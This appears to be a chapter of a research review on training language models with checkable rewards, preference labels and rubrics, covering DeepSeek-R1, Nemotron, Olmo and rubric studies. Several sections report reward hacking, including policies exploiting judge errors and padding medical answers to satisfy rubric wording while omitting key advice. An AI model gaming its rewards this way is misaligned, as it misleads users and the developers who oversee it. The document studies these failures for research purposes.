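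In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave checkable rewards a much larger role. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being explicitly taught to.

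### Whether weak preference labels drove the change

DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", meaning that the policy finds ways to score highly without doing the task well. They added that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. Neither reason concerns unreliable labels on close pairs, which we would expect developers to mention if those labels had pushed them towards checkable rewards.

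They also wanted better reasoning than people could demonstrate. They thought human examples limit a model to human ways of thinking and often leave out useful steps, such as checking an answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes a passage from the R1 report that describes the supervised data used in earlier work as "time-intensive to gather". These objections all concern written demonstrations rather than preference labels.

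DeepSeek came closest to the problem of unresolved comparisons in an early attempt to reward individual steps of reasoning. According to the same account, the researchers gave this up partly because it was hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one was correct. These difficulties came from judging parts of a single answer, rather than from choosing between two good ones.

Lambert and colleagues offer slightly more support for the idea that weak labels mattered. When they added a reward model's scores to the checkable reward, the policy did worse on school maths problems, and its average results became noisier. They concluded that developers should use the checkable reward alone. The experiment doesn't show that near-ties caused the noise, because a reward model can also be wrong about answers that raters would find easy to compare.

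Training against a reward model with PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one and gave slightly better results. The researchers therefore used DPO to train on preferences and PPO mainly for rewards that a program can check.

Weak labels may still have contributed indirectly to the change to rewards that a program can check. A reward model trained on doubtful comparisons will probably make more errors among the policy's best answers, and a policy exploits those errors when it trains for a long time. But even a reward model trained on perfectly reliable labels can fail on answers unlike those in its training data. On the available evidence, the main reasons for the change were reward hacking, cost and the aim of better reasoning, and near-ties were at most a minor reason.

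DeepSeek did filter out close pairs elsewhere in the project, when it trained a reward model for helpfulness. It used its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. It then averaged the four scores and kept only pairs with a difference of more than 1 point, "to ensure meaningful distinctions". It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected answers similar across the dataset, which had 66,000 pairs in the end.

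### What preferences added to DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero was good at maths but unpleasant to read. Its reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly on tests of ordinary conversation. DeepSeek therefore built the finished R1 in several stages, starting again from the same base model:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
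| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The third row shows that training on reasoning raised the maths score by 15 points but had little overall effect on the two chat tests. The last stage barely changed the maths score but raised the chat scores by about 25 and 17 points.

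That is decent evidence that the policy learned something from preferences that it hadn't learned from checkable rewards. However, the last stage also added general instruction data, so the reward model may not account for all of the gain. The chat tests use language models as judges, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using Arena Hard's prompt format. Part of the gain may therefore come from training the policy to write answers that such judges prefer.

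DeepSeek used the preference reward only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on that reward for longer could lead to reward hacking. It could train on checkable rewards for much longer, and trained R1-Zero on them for 10,400 steps.

### Preferences in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

Open developers have since kept some form of preference signal, but they place it at different points in training. Olmo 3, which Ettinger and colleagues describe, had preference training before RLVR, as Tülu 3 did. Its preference pairs came from models of different strength, so no person had to compare the answers. For the version that answers without visible reasoning, the developers also adjusted answer lengths in these pairs to encourage concise replies. They report that the model stayed concise through RLVR.

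NVIDIA has tried the reverse order. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, then RLHF. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), RLVR is the main stage, a separate stage covers software engineering, and RLHF comes after both to improve instruction following, robustness and "overall interaction quality". The October 2026 models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* combine RLVR and RLHF in one stage, where each answer goes to a checker or a reward model, depending on the task.

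The boundary between the methods has also become less clear. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes chat and safety in its RLVR stage alongside maths and code, and Olmo 3 extends RLVR to general chat. No simple test can establish that a conversation went well, so readers can't reliably tell from the name of a training stage whether its rewards involve someone's judgment. Developers also sometimes use "RLHF" when a language model, rather than a person, supplied the labels.

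DeepSeek has gone furthest in replacing human preference labels. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained specialist models for different fields, using programs or test cases to check answers where it could. For other tasks, it stopped using reward models that output a single number, on the grounds that they need extensive human annotation. Instead, the model being trained assesses answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its assessments and its answers. DeepSeek says this needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. One final model then learned to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the final model had written.

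DeepSeek's reason is again the cost of annotation. In these recipes, preferences and other judgments mostly cover conversation, style and general helpfulness, and models do much of the labelling.

The leading closed developers may do something different. They publish little about their training, and Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024 no developer of a top 50 model on Chatbot Arena had released that model's post-training data. Their spending on expert annotators suggests that these companies still value human judgment, but it doesn't show how much of the money goes to comparing answers.

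### What a checker can get wrong

Suppose that in the group of eight, a third program passes because the tests don't cover the case where it fails. All three passing programs then have an advantage of +1.29, and training reinforces the faulty one as strongly as the two correct ones. If the checker instead rejects one of the two correct answers, perhaps because it accepts only "0.5" and the policy wrote "1/2", that answer has an advantage of −0.38. A checker makes the same mistake every time it is given the same answer, so these errors are a form of label bias.

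Wen and colleagues' programming experiment may be an example. It rewarded programs for passing two simple tests but hardly made them more correct. It is a weak example, though, because the experiment's code had cut off many of the prompts.

Lambert and colleagues also found over-optimization with checkable rewards. When they weakened the KL penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. They also saw over-optimization on instructions with constraints, where a program can check that a response has three paragraphs but not that it answers the question.

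A checker can mark every answer correctly and still miss part of what people want. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance, but the researchers kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read, which a test of correctness could not have shown them.

Benchmark gains can also overstate how much a policy learned from its checker. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that scores can rise substantially even when the rewards are spurious, possibly because the model had already seen the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues removed material that overlapped with test questions from the data for one set of their models so that other researchers could study RLVR without this problem.

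Many tasks have no checker. DeepSeek's researchers give writing as an example, and for such tasks they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Other tasks have checkers that are too slow. Long evaluation times kept DeepSeek from using reinforcement learning widely on software engineering in R1, although NVIDIA gave software engineering a dedicated training stage the following year.

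Developers can extend checking to new fields by creating their own questions. For the finance tasks in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, a language model wrote questions about company filings, and NVIDIA used repeated model runs to confirm that each question had a good answer. But if the models make the same mistake about a filing, the answer key will contain it and the policy will learn it.

### Whether human judgment sets a ceiling

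In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human judgment limits what an AI system can discover. A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. If the rater doesn't appreciate a better strategy, the system gets no credit for finding it and won't learn to use it. Silver and Sutton therefore want systems to learn mainly from measured results in the world.

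They describe an extreme case of a difference that raters can't detect. If a new proof technique looks no better to raters than a familiar one, the preference labels will split evenly or favour the familiar one, no matter how many a developer collects. A program that checks the proof would reward the new technique whenever it worked.

R1-Zero offers some support for this view. It learned to reason without human examples and scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8% for the finished R1. But R1 did far better in programming contests, with a rating of 2029 to R1-Zero's 1444. The two models differed in too many ways to tell whether human input had held R1 back, and much of that input was demonstrations rather than preference labels.

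A policy can surpass the people who judge it, because recognising good work is easier than producing it. Their judgment still limits how good the policy can get, because errors that all the raters share will remain.

A stronger reply is that checkers also limit what a policy can learn. People choose the questions and decide what counts as passing, and a policy that always passes has nothing more to learn from the test. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician would have thought of, but it can't determine which theorems are worth proving or which of two valid proofs explains more.

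For some tasks, the result that matters is a person's reaction. A letter of condolence succeeds if it comforts the person who receives it. Silver and Sutton count a person's report of how a cake tasted as a measured result, but they object to judging the recipe without baking it. The equivalent for two good letters would be to ask the recipients how much the letters comforted them. That would be slower than asking a rater to choose between the letters, but it would measure the comfort they gave.

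## Rubrics in place of pairwise choice

A rubric is a list of explicit, weighted criteria for grading a single answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing. To train a language model this way, developers usually prepare a separate rubric for each prompt, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

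reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

### Two good answers, five criteria

Suppose someone asks how to thaw a frozen turkey by Thursday. Two answers are clear and sensible, and a rater calls them equal. A rubric separates them:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends thawing in the fridge | 3 | met | met |
| Gives the time needed for the bird's weight | 3 | met | met |
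| Warns against thawing on the counter | 2 | met | not met |
| Offers a faster method | 1 | not met | met |
| Gives the time the thawed bird will keep | 1 | met | met |
| Reward | | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The judge answers five simple questions about each answer and never has to compare the two. A scores higher because whoever wrote the rubric gave the warning twice the weight of the faster method. If the author had swapped those two weights, B would have won by the same margin.

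That choice can have a large effect on training, because GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt. If four of the policy's eight answers score 0.9 and the other four score 0.8, the advantages are as large as if four had passed a maths check and four had failed.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a program-checked reward is a rubric with a single criterion. If that criterion is that the final answer matches the known solution, the weighted share of criteria met can only be 1 or 0. With more criteria, an answer can earn partial credit.

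The researchers at the data-labelling company Scale AI wanted to extend RLVR to fields such as medicine, where a program often can't check the answer. They also objected that preference-based reward models are influenced by length and formatting and need large numbers of comparisons. They didn't give near-ties as a reason.

The researchers collected about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Language models, guided by a reference answer, wrote the rubrics and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

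Compared with training on a judge's overall score from 1 to 10, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% in HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted share. Rubrics therefore helped most as guidance for an overall judgment, at least in this experiment. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a generic list of criteria used for every prompt.

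HealthBench probably overstates the method's benefit, because it also grades answers against rubrics and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. The multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, but the gain on them was much smaller. More importantly, the experiments compared rubrics with a judge's scores, not with a reward model trained on preference labels, so they don't establish that rubrics are better than pairwise choice.

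### Ties between answers that meet the criteria

If both turkey answers met all five criteria, each would get a reward of 1, and the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them. A fixed rubric therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves, just as a maths problem does once the policy always solves it.

Imperfect answers can also tie. One that lacks only the warning scores 0.8, and so does one that lacks both the faster method and the time the bird will keep. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) address this by treating which criteria an answer meets as evidence about its overall quality. Unlike fixed weights, their method accounts for how strongly each criterion separates the policy's current answers. With a small Qwen model, it scored 1.7 points higher than standard GRPO on average across four test sets.

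*Chasing the Tail* contains good evidence that rubrics have trouble with strong answers. Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics written from the prompt alone favoured the same answer as GPT-4.1 in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Agreement could fall below the 50% expected from random guessing because the researchers counted ties as errors. If the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 in 65% of the pairs where their scores differed, about 38% of the stronger model's pairs would have been ties.

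### Adding criteria that separate the best answers

The same team developed a way to refine rubrics until they can tell excellent answers from merely great ones. Of all the alternatives to pairwise choice, this is the clearest case of researchers changing the training signal because good answers were hard to rank. The procedure works as follows:

1. Score all the candidate answers to a prompt with the current rubric.
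2. Take the two answers with the highest scores.
3. Show them to a language model and ask it to identify what separates them.
4. Have the model add those differences to the rubric as criteria. It can also reword, split or delete existing ones.
5. Repeat with the new rubric, which may put a different pair at the top.

In one example, a girl has repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then adds several criteria, two of which separate the answers. One requires urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the other a mention of additional nerves the clot may affect. The first answer now scores 25 out of 27 and the second 22.

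The new rubric breaks the tie, but the result depends on which differences GPT-4.1 treated as important. The rubric gives no credit for the second answer's explanation of how veins without valves let the infection spread from the face. A doctor might agree that imaging matters more than this explanation, but that ranking is still a judgment.

To test the procedure, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics made in different ways. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base:

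| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

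Better answers produced more useful rubrics, and further rounds helped again. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, a design chosen to keep disagreement between writer and judge from affecting the results. The win rates therefore show how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from people's. Scores on tests with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance, so at least some of the improvement was not specific to GPT-4.1's preferences.

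The choice of general prompts also favoured rubrics. The researchers left out creative writing and other open-ended requests, and chose prompts for which one answer could be objectively better. The results therefore provide little evidence about pairs on which people disagree because their tastes differ.

Even the refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the strong pairs. Refining them with four pairs of great answers raised agreement from 40.3% to 49.2%, and refining them with more varied pairs, which produced the best policy, raised it from the same starting point to 47.9%.

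The health experiment also directly compared rubrics with preference labels. An ordinary reward model, trained on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of the base model's answers, led to a win rate of 26.8%. That beat the initial rubrics and matched those refined with one great pair. Adding preference labels on Gemini's answers raised the win rate to 30.7%, still below the best rubrics' 34.4%.

This is some evidence that a model can learn more from a refined rubric than from preference labels from the same source. But GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, while the reward model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so part of the difference may come from the stronger judge.

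### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians for its 5,000 medical conversations. This let Gunjal and colleagues train policies on rubrics from different authors and test them on 1,000 held-out conversations:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
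| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model can evidently write rubrics about as useful as clinicians' when it has a good reference answer. Its 1.1-point lead is too small to mean much. The model's rubrics worked less well without a reference, so expert knowledge still seems to matter even if experts don't write the criteria themselves.

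Other results are consistent with this but less direct. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models writing rubrics without examples missed much of the detail in human-written ones, and that showing them rubrics for similar questions helped. However, it measured similarity to human rubrics, and a different rubric could be just as good.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 expert-prepared examples, each with 10 to 40 criteria, raised the score on a separate test of instruction following by 8.4 points. The researchers suggest that experts notice practical distinctions that are hard to get from a model. They call their comparison with model-written rubrics only suggestive, because the starting models and training methods also differed.

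A cheaper option is to have experts explain their judgments and turn the explanations into a rubric. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades in terms of four qualities, such as whether a rewrite kept the names and dates in the question. A judge model then scored new rewrites on those qualities.

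The researchers combined this rubric with an automatic measure of the search results. Rewards differed within 44% of groups of rewrites, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, so the policy could learn from far more prompts. Search performance improved by up to 6% or 6.7%, depending on the measure. The automatic measure also gave partial credit, so the experts' criteria may account for only some of these gains. Although the researchers had financial services in mind, they tested the method on general-knowledge questions.

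### Qualities that are hard to check

Some qualities are easy to list in a rubric but hard to judge. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded 30 essays on 16 criteria. Language models had written 24 of the essays and school students had written six. The models' essays averaged 18 points higher on a 100-point scale, and almost half of that lead came from spelling and a suitable formal style.

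The models' essays received the maximum score in all 72 ratings of spelling and 70 of the 72 ratings of style, so these criteria could no longer separate one model's essay from another's. The students did as well or better on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on those qualities. The study is small, but it illustrates a likely problem with rubrics. When answers are good, they all get full marks on the criteria that are easy to check, so their ranking depends on the criteria that judges rate least reliably.

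### Judge errors on single criteria

A judge model can also mark a criterion as met when it isn't, and a policy can learn to produce answers that cause this error. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained policies with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they used three frontier models to check the criteria for which a policy had newly gained credit.

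With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger judge, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common error, about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Developers can reduce this error by splitting such criteria, but a better judge seems to help more.

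The three checking models could all make the same errors. Physicians, too, often disagree about whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion, so some of these decisions may have no clear right answer.

### Meeting the wording without the substance

A policy can exploit a rubric even when the judge applies it correctly. In the same study, the three frontier models compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against its starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

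When judged without the rubric, the trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The researchers think this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The imbalance arises because it is easier to list useful facts than every way an answer could go wrong. HealthBench's criteria have a similar but smaller imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on content to include. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

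*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to see a doctor. A policy can meet it by adding the same sentence to every answer, whether or not the patient is in danger.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

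The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the reward would encourage. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore make up for omitting important advice by naming more relevant items. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% didn't restore the lost score, so length alone can't explain the drop.

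This is strong evidence of a problem in medical advice, although language models rather than clinicians did the scoring. The evidence applies less to writing tasks, where judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

### Making rubric rewards harder to exploit

One remedy from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets the whole group. An answer also loses the group's credit if it makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and slightly improved the score on the detailed criteria.

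Grouping can bring ties back, however. If the fridge and counter criteria for the turkey form one group and the other three criteria form another, each group has a total weight of 5. Answer A meets only the first group in full and answer B only the second, so both now score 0.5. The only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, which leaves less room to exploit the rubric but also provides less information about good answers.

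Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, instead give an answer no reward if it fails any essential criterion. If the counter warning were essential, B would score 0 and A would keep its 0.9. Their method also uses programs to check individual criteria where possible. A language model extracts a value, such as a time or a number, from the answer without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two.

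Yu and colleagues spread out scores that are bunched together to help distinguish close answers. Otherwise, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten might both score above 0.9 on a criterion. Spreading the scores is useful when they are accurate, but it would also magnify a judge's small errors.

They trained a model to answer questions about images and compared their method with ordinary RLVR on three collections of training data. Their method's average scores across 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher. The gain is modest, and the tasks usually have a correct answer, so the results don't show how well the method would handle tact or style.

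Other researchers change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and weights during training in response to the policy's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so that the policy can't keep training against the same list. It also regularly compares the training judge with a stronger one to find criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

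### Where the fine judgment goes

A rubric mostly moves fine judgment from the rater to whoever sets the criteria and weights. In the turkey example, the rubric's author had to decide whether a safety warning was worth more than a faster method, so the judge needed no fine judgment. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 made the same kind of decision each time it distinguished between two excellent answers.

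The weights may matter less than this suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their exact weights, although a judge that reads the whole rubric can still give some criteria more weight without the labels.

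Like a reference answer, a rubric that an expert writes for one prompt applies to every answer the policy gives to that prompt. Other people can read the criteria and object to them, which they can't easily do with the reasons behind a preference label. And a rater who can't tell which turkey answer is better may still be sure that a good answer should include the warning.

These advantages depend on someone knowing what makes one answer better. If whoever writes a rubric misses the false step in a proof, the criteria may not cover it. A criterion can also settle a matter of taste, as a written rule for an AI judge can, but settling it doesn't make the answers better.

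A rubric for a letter of condolence might require it to name the person who died, mention a shared memory and avoid advice. A good policy will soon meet all of these criteria every time, so they will no longer separate one of its letters from another. The rubric could also ask whether the letter would comfort its reader, but a judge scoring that faces much the same question as a rater choosing between two good letters.
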